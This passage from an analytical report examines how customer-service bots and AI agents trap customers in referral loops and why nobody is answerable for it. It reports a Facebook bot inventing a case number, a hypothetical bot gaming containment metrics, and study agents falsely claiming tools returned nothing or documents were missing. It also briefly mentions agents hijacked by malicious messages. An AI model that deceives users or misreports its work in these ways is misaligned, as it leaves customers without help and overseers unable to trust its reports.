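According to Pan, an audit six months after the launch followed the path from end to end and found that no person had touched any of the escalations it sampled, though Pan doesn't say how many there were. The customers were waiting for a reply while their cases went round inside one organisation. This was not a referral loop, because nobody told them to go anywhere.

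As Pan tells it, both teams acted reasonably. The support team had too many tickets and automated some of the work. The other team needed a fallback and connected its agent to a queue that people were reading at the time. Neither team's review covered what the other's software did with a ticket, because neither team knew the other was involved. The seller, the carrier and the card issuer had the same problem, but here a single manager could have looked at both teams' software.

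The agent had no way to notice the change. It received the same confirmation that a ticket was open whether a person read the ticket, another program read it, or nobody did. Twilio, which sells communications software, documents a similar tool that an AI model calls when a conversation needs a human. The tool sends the reason for the handoff and some data to a "Studio Flow", an automated workflow. Whether a person sees them depends on how the company using the tool has built that workflow. This makes Pan's account technically plausible, but it isn't evidence that the events happened.

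The organisation's figures would not have revealed the problem. Every escalation produced a ticket, so the success rate for escalations stayed at 100%. Pan proposes instead measuring the human-touch rate, which is the share of escalated cases on which a person took at least one logged action. In the audit's sample, this rate was zero. A comment, status change or reply would count if a person made it, but not if an agent did so using an employee's account. If an agent escalates 500 cases and people act on 200 of them, the human-touch rate is 40%, even though all 500 have tickets.

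A high human-touch rate doesn't show that anyone solved the problem, because opening a ticket, pasting in the carrier's link and closing it counts as a logged action by an employee. The rate also leaves out customers whose bot never escalates their case. In the invented example with only bots, no company escalates anything, so the rate can't be calculated. Anyone tracking it would also need to know how many customers the bot sent elsewhere.

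Even with only one agent, an escalation may never reach a person if nobody has the job of reading the tickets. In *The Human Escalation Path Nobody Staffed* (2026), Pan describes design reviews in which everyone accepts a box labelled "escalate to human" and the code behind it works as intended. Pan's summary of the essay adds that the box often leads to a queue with no owner, no promised response time and no one on call. "Often" is Pan's impression and isn't based on a count.

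Sometimes there may not even be a ticket. Facebook's bot gave Daniel Fisk Bennett a case number, and in the conversation, which KIRO 7 published in April 2026, he asked whether it was really escalating his problem. It assured him it was. When he later asked whether it had misled him, it answered, "Yeah, kinda", said it had made up the number "to play along", and offered to create a real request.

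This confession is weak evidence, because Fisk Bennett's question had already suggested the answer and a bot that can invent a ticket could also invent a confession. KIRO 7 asked Meta for comment three times over ten days and received no reply, so nobody outside the company can say whether a ticket existed.

Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the station that the behaviour didn't surprise her. Developers train chatbots to satisfy the people who use them, she said, and a false ticket number can satisfy someone as well as a real one. She was describing chatbots in general and had not inspected Meta's.

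Companies can at least partly prevent invented tickets. A guide from Salesforce, which sells customer service software, suggests letting a bot escalate only after it has run the action that creates a case. That would ensure a case exists before the handoff. The company would still need to stop the bot from typing a number that didn't come from the case system, and someone would have to read the case.

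### What companies gain when customers leave

One reason companies don't notice customers going round in circles is that many judge a bot by its containment rate. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that a customer who gets a reply, closes the chat and never asks for an employee counts as a success. He quotes an anonymous comment to New York City's government from someone who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dose, the caller could either go to the pharmacy or do without the prescription, and the pharmacy could count the call as contained either way.

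Suppliers admit that containment rate is easy to inflate. Fini's *Chatbot Containment Rate* defines it as the share of a bot's conversations that end inside the automated channel, including those where the customer leaves in anger. Fini warns that a bot can raise its rate by hiding the button for reaching an employee, sending people through the same menus again, or keeping them there until they give up. Parloa's *What is containment rate in a contact center* distinguishes true containment, where the customer has no need to come back, from apparent containment, where the software recorded the contact as complete.

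Decagon, another supplier, recommends a stricter count, which treats a conversation as unresolved if the customer contacts the company again about the same issue within 24 hours. Parloa suggests watching for repeat contacts within seven days. Either rule helps when the customer returns to the same company, but a referral sends the customer to a different one. In the invented example with bots only, 34% of the customers at any company will eventually return to it. Even if they all came back within 24 hours, the company would still report 66% containment after settling only 10% of the cases it received. Its reported rate would fall within the 60% to 80% that Fini gives as the usual industry benchmark.

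The definition can also affect what a bot costs, because a supplier that charges by outcome earns more when silence counts as an outcome. According to My AskAI's *What is Containment Rate*, which compares rival products, Zendesk counts a ticket as resolved by its bot if the ticket stays closed for 72 hours, and Gorgias counts a conversation as resolved if the customer doesn't reply. My AskAI competes with both companies, so it has a reason to present their definitions in a poor light, but it cites their pricing pages for them.

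Public agencies have similar trouble with measurement. In June 2026 the watchdog for the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published an audit of the agency's chatbots and live chat, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*. MeriTalk reported that the auditors found the IRS had no performance measures for the chat tools it uses in collecting debts and relied on data with significant inaccuracies. The IRS had spent about $7.2 million on chatbots and live chat over two years. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, has told the agency to measure whether it resolved the taxpayer's issue, not only whether the taxpayer reached a bot or a person.

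A published average can also hide how long people wait when they insist on speaking to someone. The Social Security Administration's average speed of answer on its phone lines was 13.3 minutes in June 2025, but callers who stayed on hold for an agent instead of asking for a callback waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

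These examples could all be carelessness, but some companies deliberately make it harder to reach a person, a practice critics call "sludge". In February 2025 The Register obtained internal documents from HP. According to heise online's summary of them, *Intentional waiting times on the phone*, HP kept callers in at least five European countries on hold for at least 15 minutes. A recorded message apologised for the delay and suggested the website and a chatbot. PC Gamer adds that callers heard this message however busy the lines were.

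HP's stated aim was to get more customers to use its online support, and heise online reports that it also wanted to lower the cost of warranty cases. Each week it checked how many callers had left the queue for another channel. HP dropped the delay after the documents became public, saying customers had shown that phone support was sometimes indispensable. The documents are unusually direct evidence of intent, but they concern one company and one policy, and they don't show how many of the callers who left the queue got help online.

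An economic model shows why a company might want this sort of friction. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) consider a company whose first-level staff can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to go to a manager, which takes time and effort. Some people with minor or false complaints won't bother, so the company pays out less, which can increase its profit. According to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*, the researchers drew on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure customer service across industries. Their result therefore doesn't show how many companies use friction for this reason.

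A referral loop sorts customers in much the same way. In the invented example, each contact has a 10% chance of settling the case. If every settlement were a full refund, another contact would be worth £14 to the buyer of a £140 lamp and £2 to the buyer of a £20 cushion. Most people would give up on the cushion refund after one or two chats. But the loop wouldn't screen out false claims very well, because a persistent fraudster could outlast an honest buyer who has to go to work.

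Referring people to another company may be even cheaper than the arrangement Dukes and Zhu describe, in which the company still pays a manager to hear the complaints that get through. A company that sends the customer elsewhere leaves that cost to someone else. But companies that depend on keeping customers for years tend to give them easier ways to get redress, according to the University of Minnesota, where Zhu works. The seller and the card issuer therefore have some reason to help the buyer of the lamp, whom they could lose as a customer. The carrier has less reason, because its paying customer is the seller.

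Jaques also believes that companies weigh the cost of an employee against the cost of a frustrated customer. She told KIRO 7 that they probably use software to spot customers who are very frustrated or about to cancel, and send them to a human. She was guessing, but the software in the Alibaba experiment did escalate some chats because the customer was frustrated. Where companies do this, a polite customer may stay in the loop longer than one who shows frustration.

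None of this shows that companies build referral loops deliberately. Loops can occur without intent because a company can't easily see them without a shared case number. The seller has an order number, the carrier a tracking number and the card issuer a transaction reference. The seller also knows the tracking number, but it identifies the parcel, not the dispute. When the buyer returns to the seller's bot, nothing in the seller's records shows that the carrier has already sent the buyer away.

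### How computer networks stop loops

Engineers had to deal with loops between automatic systems, including email programs, long before AI agents existed. Suppose an employee goes on holiday and sets an automatic reply, and a support system emails her about a ticket. Her mailbox replies that she is away. The support system treats this as a new message and sends an acknowledgement, which triggers another automatic reply. The two programs can keep replying to each other until somebody stops them.

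*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out rules to prevent such circles. An automatic reply should include a hidden line that marks it as automatic, and programs should not send automatic replies to messages with that marker. A program that tells people someone is away should also wait several days, seven by default, before sending the same reply to the same person again. This limits the damage if the other program ignores the marker.

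Makers of customer service software have known about these rules for years. Dovetail Software's *Avoid Mickey Mouse Email Loops* (2009) explained the marker and warned about services that reply to automatic responses. Even so, Pan also summarises an essay, *The OOO Auto-Reply Your Agent Did Not Read*, about AI agents that contact a named employee for help, get an out-of-office message and get stuck in a loop with it until someone on call notices. If the message followed Moore's recommendation, the agent's software could recognise it by the marker without understanding the text.

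Loops between companies are a closer parallel. A content delivery network (CDN) stores copies of websites on servers around the world so pages load faster. A website may use several CDNs from different companies, and one may forward a visitor's request to another. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019) explain in *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* that the forwarding rules can be complicated and that several parties may manage them. A request can therefore come back to a CDN that has already forwarded it and go round again.

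Content delivery networks (CDNs) can detect loops with a header called "CDN-Loop", a line that travels with the request. Each CDN adds its own name to the header before passing the request on. If a CDN receives a request that already contains its name, the request has looped, and the CDN can stop it without any information about the other CDNs' rules.

Ludin and colleagues worked at three competing companies, Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare, and much of their document deals with how such a scheme could fail. Every CDN must leave the other names in place, because removing one hides the loop from the company it belongs to. Anyone can write a false header, so a CDN shouldn't trust its contents blindly. The header can also reveal which companies a website uses. An older header called "Via" could in theory have been used to detect loops, but some servers already used it for other purposes, so they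 created a new one and asked that nobody use it for anything else.

A hop limit is simpler because it only requires counting. Each internet packet carries a number that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. Web server software can apply a similar limit to CDN-Loop. GetPageSpeed describes a module that counts how many times a request has passed through and blocks it after too many.

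Discarding a request works for a web page, since the visitor can reload it. A customer's case needs the opposite treatment: when it reaches the limit, it should go to someone who can decide it. A customer service version would need:

- a case number that every company accepts and the customer can carry from one to the next, perhaps inside the referral link
- a list of the companies that have already had the case, and what each one did
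- a signature on each entry, so that nobody can forge or quietly remove it
- a rule that a bot may not refer a case again if its own company is already on the list
- an employee with the authority to decide the cases that the rule stops

The list would raise a privacy problem, because the seller could learn from it that the buyer had already asked the card issuer to reverse the payment. The companies might solve this by sharing only the case number and referral count, but then an employee would have to ask the buyer what had happened.

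Timing matters as much as the marker. In the invented example, 44% of the customers who start at company A give up before any of them gets back there. The table compares several arrangements for customers who start at A. The last two rest on the generous assumptions that employees decide every case they receive and that nobody gives up while waiting for them.

| Arrangement | Cases settled | Average contacts | Cases an employee sees |
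|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 33% | 3.3 | None |
| Company A's staff review what its bot would refer and settle half | 61% | 1.9 | 70% |
| An employee decides any case that returns to A | 56% | 2.5 | 34% |
| An employee decides any case that has had one referral | 80% | 1.7 | 70% |

Loop detection needs the fewest employees, but it helps only customers who persist long enough to complete a loop. A limit of one referral settles far more cases and takes about twice as much staff attention. Under either rule, the employee doesn't have to decide in the customer's favour. In the lamp case, a written refusal from the seller would be enough for the card issuer to take the dispute.

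Companies have less reason to adopt such a scheme than CDNs did. A loop between servers can turn one request into thousands per second and overload the operators' own machines. A referral loop mostly wastes the customer's time, and the company may record each visit as a contained contact. Sellers, carriers and banks therefore seem unlikely to agree on a scheme voluntarily unless loops start to cost them money.

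A company could follow another of Moore's recommendations on its own. Moore advises that a service that answers email automatically should send its replies from an address that reaches the person who maintains the service. The seller's bot could put a similar address under every referral. That address would help the buyer of the lamp only if somebody who could approve a £140 refund read the messages.

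## Why call it an accountability failure and not just bad service?

A buyer who has talked to four bots and still has no lamp has had bad service by anyone's standard. To call it a failure of accountability is to make a stronger claim, that the companies could answer faster, more politely and more accurately and the buyer would still be stuck. The argument for that claim has three steps:

- The outcome harms someone.
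- Each company can truthfully say that its own part worked.
- Nobody who could put the whole thing right has to answer for it.

Harm that nobody has to answer for is enough to create an accountability gap. When bad service comes from a bot giving a wrong answer or a clerk losing a form, the company has a fault to find and usually a reason to fix it. But if every part did what its owner intended, a manager who looks for a fault won't find one, so the usual cure for bad service doesn't help.

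Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on what the word "accountability" should cover, which no survey can settle. The evidence consists of philosophical argument and one mathematical paper, applied to the cases already described.

### Testing the argument

Harm is the easiest part to show. The ebike buyer was out about $1,700, and the mortgage applicant's refinancing was on hold. Some loops only waste an evening, and it would be an exaggeration to call it an accountability gap when someone can't find out a shop's opening hours. A buyer can also be harmed without being in the right. If a neighbour has the lamp, the seller may owe no refund, but never getting a refusal still harms the buyer, because the card issuer won't take the dispute without one.

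The claim that each part worked needs qualifying. In the lamp case, the carrier's delivery failed, and somebody recorded a delivery that never happened. The complaint handling did work, since each bot read its company's records correctly and applied its company's rule. Similarly, in the credit report disputes, the lender did compare the dispute with its own records, but the records were wrong. The claim doesn't fit other cases, such as Assurant letting a false entry go through its system after an employee had acknowledged the mistake, or FedEx losing the ebike, as it admitted.

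Almost any company can make a failure look like somebody else's by defining its own part narrowly enough. The seller's bot did its job if the seller only has to apply its rule for parcels marked "delivered", but it did half the job at most if the seller also has to find out whether the carrier will help the people it sends there. A company's claim that its part worked may therefore be true and still be a poor defence.

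The claim that nobody has to answer is the easiest step in the argument to challenge, because somebody usually could put things right. A manager at the seller could approve a £140 payment to the buyer this afternoon. That wouldn't find the parcel, but it would end the harm. The argument therefore has to be that nobody can make this manager answer. The buyer can't reach the manager, the carrier has no reason to ask, and the manager's own boss sees only a chat recorded as contained. A court might make the seller answer, but suing over a lamp can easily take time worth more than £140 to the buyer.

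So the gap is practical, and people with enough money, patience or publicity can overcome it. Facebook changed the name on Daniel Fisk Bennett's page while a television station was interviewing him. If the timing was no coincidence, somebody at the company could have changed it all along, and Fisk Bennett had lacked only the leverage to make them do it.

### Many hands

Political theorists ran into a similar difficulty with governments. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued for judging individuals on their own contributions rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together.

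Both easy answers work poorly in the lamp case too. The seller's chief executive may never have heard of the referral rule, and "the retail industry" can't refund anyone. Judging the managers one by one is fairer, but it finds only several small faults. A legislature or a minister can at least summon and question all the officials in one government, but only a court or a regulator has authority over the seller, the carrier and the card issuer together.

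The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three other barriers: people accept software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software owners disclaim liability. "The system says it was delivered" is a familiar example of blaming the computer. Bugs matter less here, since a referral loop can happen without one. People expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, a more complex system makes it harder to say who is responsible.

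### Machines that nobody can predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias attributes the problem to the machine's unpredictability. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they know about and can control. A manufacturer normally hands control to the user through the operating manual, which may be unwritten. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down the house in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

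A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap. He allows, though, that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

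Most of what is known about referral loops doesn't fit this account. Matthias contrasts learning machines with older programs built from explicit rules, which people can inspect at any time and correct when necessary. "If the parcel is marked delivered, give the carrier's link" is a rule of that kind. The manager who approved it can predict exactly what the bot will do, and could find out what the carrier's bot does next by trying it.

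An AI agent could produce a harder case. Suppose a company trained its bot to raise the containment rate, and the bot learned that sending people to other companies ended chats quickly. Nobody would have written that rule, and it might go unnoticed for months. But the company would have chosen what to reward, and bot suppliers warn that the containment rate is easy to inflate, so the company could hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

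### Four gaps

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that unpredictable machines account for only one of four kinds of responsibility gap, and that gaps also arise in systems that learn little or nothing, such as bureaucracies and large companies. The table applies these distinctions to the lamp.

| Gap | What is missing | Does the lamp case have it? |
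|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, given what they intended, knew or controlled | Partly. Each manager has an excuse, though a weak one, since any of them could have asked where the referral led |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | Yes. No employee can explain the whole circle, and the companies have no occasion to discuss it |
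| Public accountability | Public bodies that explain their actions to citizens | No, because all three companies are private. The Atlanta police's phone bot could raise the question |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to act on it | Yes. Each manager checked a rule, and none felt obliged to check where customers went next |

Of the four, active responsibility seems the best fit. Once the link has gone out, people regard the customer as someone else's concern, even if nobody has behaved badly or lost control of a machine.

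Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a gap in culpability gives people who can always excuse themselves less reason to prevent the next failure, and makes victims less likely to get compensation. Victims may also want a scapegoat. In customer service, the most likely scapegoat is the call-centre employee who reads out a script they had no say in.

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist partly because they disagree about what should count as one. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective and would replace it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

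### Accountability sinks

Dan Davies, an investment bank analyst, comes closest to describing what happened to the lamp buyer. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he uses "accountability sink" for anything that removes the ownership of a decision, such as a rule book, a set of best practices or a computer system. It separates the people who make decisions from the people who are affected by them, so complaints no longer reach anyone who could change the rule.

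An accountability sink can be entirely predictable, and it needs no automation. The seller's referral rule works as one because the manager who approved it hears nothing from the buyers it sends away. By the time those buyers lose patience, they are messaging the carrier's bot, and the carrier has no reason to pass their messages back. If the complaints stayed within one company, an audit might find them, but when companies refer customers to each other, complaints about one company's rule end up in another's chat logs.

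Of the theories so far, many hands and accountability sinks best explain a loop of written rules. Many hands explains why no one person made the loop, and accountability sinks explain why nobody hears about it and breaks it. Matthias's responsibility gap adds little unless bots begin to learn for themselves where to refer people.

### The Accountability Horizon

A mathematical paper makes a much stronger claim. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no legitimate way of dividing responsibility among individuals exists. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and they give each member a share of responsibility for each type of outcome. The division has to satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

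- **Attributability:** only members whose actions affected the chance of the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability:** no member's share can be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that member did and knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share must reach some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

They score an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One is how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with 0.8 on the first and 0.9 on the second scores 0.72.

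The difficulty arises when people and AI agents influence each other in a circle. Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such circle, and *a* the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in these circles. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the circle, and that no member can foresee them with a probability above 1 − *a*, because each has to guess what a partly independent agent will do. By the foreseeability condition, no share can be larger than that. The shares together therefore come to at most *n*(1 − *a*), and completeness requires them to reach 1:

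*n*(1 − *a*) ≥ 1

*a* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

That limit, the Accountability Horizon, is 1/2 for a circle of two and 2/3 for a circle of three. Above it, part of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

One of the paper's examples is a trading firm whose programs' lowest autonomy score is 0.621. The smallest circle has three members, so their shares of responsibility can total up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all of it. If the score rises to 0.7, the shares can total only 0.9, leaving a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. More audits or oversight boards would help only if they made the programs less autonomous.

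Tibebu and Shemtaga invented these figures, and they checked the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, not on real companies. The simulation calculated the unassigned responsibility with the theorem's own formula, so its results were bound to agree with the theorem. They say the simulation tests whether the model is consistent, not how well it fits real systems.

#### Does a chain of customer service bots qualify?

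In a referral loop, people and machines do influence each other in a circle. The buyer's message prompts the bot's reply, which determines what the buyer does next. Taken literally, the buyer and one bot already make a circle of two, so the limit would be 1/2.

The bots in the lamp case fall far below the theorem's limit. The seller's manager approved the referral rule, so a bot that follows it hardly ever does something the manager wouldn't approve. If it did so 5% of the time, its autonomy score could not exceed 0.05. Because the theorem uses the lowest score, a scripted phone menu in each circle would keep the chain under the limit, even if the other bots were highly autonomous.

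The proof also needs an outcome that nobody outside the circle affects. The managers are outside it, since they take no part in the chats, but their rules largely determine how the chats end. Tibebu and Shemtaga reason that an outsider's action leaves the insiders' own rules of behaviour unchanged. But it can still change the instructions the insiders receive, so the proof doesn't seem to cover a group in which someone outside the circle can give a bot new orders, which is how companies set up their bots.

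A chain of AI agents with wide discretion might one day pass the limit, and then the axioms would matter more. The foreseeability condition is the most doubtful of them. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend where one attempt in fifty ends in a crash. If this one does, the driver's share of responsibility can't exceed 2%, and nobody is responsible for the other 98%. The axioms therefore conflict even in a case with one person and no AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate division always exists below the limit, but their proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, and the driver's is 0.02.

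Under the same condition, a company would benefit from not asking questions. A manager who tested the carrier's link and learned that it leads straight back could bear a large share of the responsibility, while one who never tested it could bear only a small share. Most people would hold the manager who never tested it more responsible.

Dividing accountability into shares that sum to 1 is also odd. The seller's duty to explain its decision to the buyer doesn't shrink because the carrier owes an explanation too. Courts can also hold each of several defendants fully liable for the same harm, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. Their model can assign shares to software, too. In their hospital example, the circle consists of two AI models and one physician, so a division that satisfies every axiom could leave most of the responsibility with programs that can't answer to anyone.

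According to the paper, the impossibility would disappear if the causal condition applied to the group as a whole instead of to each member. For the lamp, that would mean holding the three companies jointly answerable and letting them settle their shares among themselves.

### Did responsibility ever leave the people in charge?

Some writers would deny that there is any gap, because they think people remain responsible throughout. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a language model can't be accountable, however capable it becomes. Making a commitment means taking part in a practice where others can challenge you, demand reasons and impose penalties. A model's output enters that practice only when people take it up and judge it. If a bot writes "your refund is on its way", the company may have made a promise, but the bot hasn't. On this view, the managers who approved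 the referral rules were responsible from the start.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, agrees that the software bears no consequences and explains why this matters in practice. People with delegated authority know before they act that misusing it could damage their careers. A bot has no career to damage, and the consequences of its actions fall on the organisation around it, usually later. DeBardeleben accepts that regulating companies may be much of the answer, as it is for autopilots and medical devices. But liability will matter mainly after the harm unless it leads companies to put controls in place before the software acts.

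Fenoglio seems right that the bot can't be the one who answers, but the argument doesn't establish which person should, so the lamp buyer is no better off. The buyer could write to all three managers, and each could explain one rule honestly and completely, but the circle would remain. An accountability gap exists when people are responsible for something but nobody can call on them to correct it.

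Software without an owner is a contrasting case. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) discuss an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court can seize a ship when its owner is out of reach, and they suggest that the law might treat some AI agents the same way. They want such agents to be "addressable", meaning that people can identify them, communicate with them and subject them to consequences.

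Customer service bots don't need anything so drastic. The seller, the carrier and the card issuer are all registered companies with headquarters, so in principle a customer can contact any of them. In practice, the customer is given a link to another company.

### Isn't this just cost-cutting?

Companies were sending customers in circles long before they had AI agents, so one could call the practice ordinary cost-cutting. The credit bureaus' dispute system and HP's deliberate phone delays support much of this view. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon make a similar point about the philosophical debate. They argue that the dispute over AI maps onto much older disputes about responsibility, in particular over the significance of reactions such as resentment and blame.

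That is a good reason not to call the problem new, but a weaker reason to deny that it is a failure of accountability. Cost-cutting explains why a company behaves as it does, while accountability concerns whether anyone can make it stop. HP, for example, hoped its delay would save money, and dropped it once the company had to explain itself in public.

Bots may still make a difference. An employee who sends the same caller away for the third time may feel embarrassed, or worry about a complaint, and go and ask someone. DeBardeleben says software lacks this pressure. That is a reason to suspect that bots make loops worse, but it isn't evidence that they do.

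### Isn't it a question of who bears the loss?

A lawyer might say that the lamp buyer has a contract problem. The parcel has vanished, and a contract or statute can determine who bears the £140 loss without anyone being blamed or having to explain what happened. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Taxes and insurance spread many losses in this way.

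For cheap goods this may well be the better approach. If the seller automatically refunded every missing-parcel claim under £150, the buyer would have the money within minutes and probably wouldn't care that nobody had explained anything. The seller might lose more to false claims, but it would save on staff and bots. Accountability matters most when a simple rule like this is missing or doesn't work.

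Even a clear rule needs somebody to apply it. If the seller bears the risk until delivery, someone has to decide whether the lamp arrived. The tracking page lists it as delivered, the buyer says it never came, and no company will decide which is right.

Some harms also can't pass from one party to another. The columnist whose phone stopped working needed Assurant to correct a record. A victim of identity theft needs the false debt removed, because a payment wouldn't fix the credit report. In these cases somebody has to check the facts and correct the record, and the customer needs a way to make them do it.

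### Telling the two apart

One way to tell whether a case is poor service or an accountability gap is to look at how the company built the process. Cockburn (2026) argues in *Accountability Is A Design Property* that nobody can assign accountability for a high-stakes AI system unless its designers provided clear decision rights, auditable evidence, and control points.

| What to check | Suggests poor service | Suggests an accountability gap |
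|---|---|---|
| The companies' own rules | A bot or employee broke one | Everyone followed them |
| The answer the customer got | A decision, even a late or unwelcome one, with reasons and a way to appeal | Only referrals |
| The person who could grant the request | The customer could reach them, and they could see the case | No such person existed, or nobody could reach them |
| The effect of faster and more accurate bots under the same rules | They would have solved the problem | The customer would have gone round the circle sooner |
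| What happens if a company refuses to explain | A manager, ombudsman or court can realistically step in | Nothing |
| How the case ended | Through the ordinary complaints process | Through publicity, or because the customer gave up |

No single row is decisive. A company can break its own rules and also leave nobody answerable, and a customer may give up on a complaint that the next employee would have settled. The type of answer and the power to grant the request should count most, because they bear directly on whether anyone was both able and required to decide the case. An employee's authority on paper shouldn't count for much if they have no time to look at the file.

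By these tests, the Xfinity customer had only poor service, because the ordinary process eventually sent someone who could fix the connection. The Assurant dispute is mixed. The columnist reached people who could start the correction, but he could not make anyone explain why an acknowledged mistake had still cut off his phone.

The ebike case looks more like an accountability gap than just bad service. Nobody the buyer reached would or could pay for the bike, and nobody had to justify leaving him with the bill. That judgment would change if he didn't use a working appeal or claims process that was open to him, which is unclear from his account.

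The lamp case, as described, is an accountability gap. A written refusal from the seller that gave a reason and a way to appeal could close it, even though the buyer would still have neither the lamp nor the £140.

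## Can anyone trace where a case was dropped?

An audit inside one organisation can find where cases stop moving, as one did in Tian Pan's account. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit across several companies. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from a survey of technical standards, laboratory experiments with AI agents and a study of public documents, none of which follows a real customer's case from one company to the next.

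### What an investigator would need

To trace the lamp case, an investigator would need a case number that all three companies share, a record of every handoff, the identity of each bot, and the name of the person under whose authority it acted. No survey seems to have asked who can get hold of these. Leaving aside what the law lets each party demand, the documented cases suggest the following:

| Record | Customer | One company | Regulator |
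|---|---|---|---|
| Shared case number | No, only a separate reference from each company | No, only its own | No, it would have to match names, dates and amounts |
| Every handoff | Their own side, if they saved it | Its own chats and transfers, but not what happened after a referral | By asking each company it supervises |
| Identity of each bot | Seldom, and they may not know it was a bot | Its own bots, if each has a separate identity | Only if the companies know |
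| Person who gave the authority | No | Only if someone recorded who approved the rule | Only if the companies know |

The buyer is the only party who knows the order of the four conversations. If they saved the chats, they could show the investigator where the case went better than any of the companies could. But the buyer can't see what happened behind each reply.

Many companies would struggle to identify even their own AI agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between systems. Only 21.9% of the organisations surveyed gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys, which work like a shared password. A log may then show which key was used for a request, but not which agent made it. Only 24.4% said they could see everything their agents sent one another.

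### How authority gets lost along a chain

A referral passes no authority between the bots, but a delegation does, and an investigator may need to know who originally granted it. Suppose the seller's agent tries to find the lamp:

1. The seller's returns manager allows the agent to investigate missing parcels. The agent receives an access token, a piece of data that tells other systems what it may do. OAuth, a widely used standard for such tokens, handles this step well.
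2. The seller's agent asks the carrier's agent for help. It can first exchange its token for one that names both the manager and itself. The carrier can check both names if it trusts the service that issued the token, but it may have no basis for trusting another company's.
3. The carrier's agent asks the agent of the local firm that made the delivery. No widely used token carries the whole chain in a form the firm can check, so it may learn only that the carrier is asking.
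4. The local firm's agent asks the company that stores its vans' location data. That company can't verify that the seller's manager authorised the search, or what limits the manager set.

Permissions should shrink at each step. If the manager allowed a search for one parcel, nobody further along should be able to look up the buyer's other orders. But companies describe permissions in different terms, so software can't reliably check that each one is narrower than the last.

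Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and concluded in April 2026 that no deployed protocol could prove, at the third or fourth handoff, which person had authorised which agent to take which action. The companies' logs don't provide this proof either, because no standard makes them consistent or lets an investigator match their entries.

Existing protocols solved parts of the problem. In A2A, the format for delegation between companies, an agent's operator writes the card that describes it, and no outside party verifies the card. A draft called AIMS, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, would tie each agent to a human or organisational owner, but its security section still read "TODO Security". Even a complete chain of delegation would prove only that someone gave permission. An agent's credentials remain valid if someone uses a malicious message to take control of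 it halfway through a task.

Later work describes much the same gap as the one found in April. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) cite a draft standard for agents' audit trails but still argue that existing logs can't establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce, reported on more than 2,500 runs in which AI agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had its own files, tools and credentials, and could reach the others only by message. In some of the 488 scenarios, a coordinating agent had to resolve customer tickets using records that other agents held.

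Some final records no longer linked to the instructions that had authorised the action, and some pairs of agents filed conflicting records. Agents handling tickets marked them as pending and gave as the reason that a tool had returned nothing, though they hadn't yet run it. No agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

Some agents also reported that a document had "not been provided" when another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. An outsider couldn't tell this mistake from a lie. The researchers could investigate because they had logs from every agent's environment, and an investigator of the lamp case would need the same kind of logs from three companies. The team used its own messaging system, so these runs don't show what every current protocol can do.

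### Finding the step that went wrong

Even if the three companies handed over complete logs, someone would still have to find the point where the case went wrong. Researchers have tested this on teams of AI agents that share one task and one log, which should be easier to trace than a dispute between companies.

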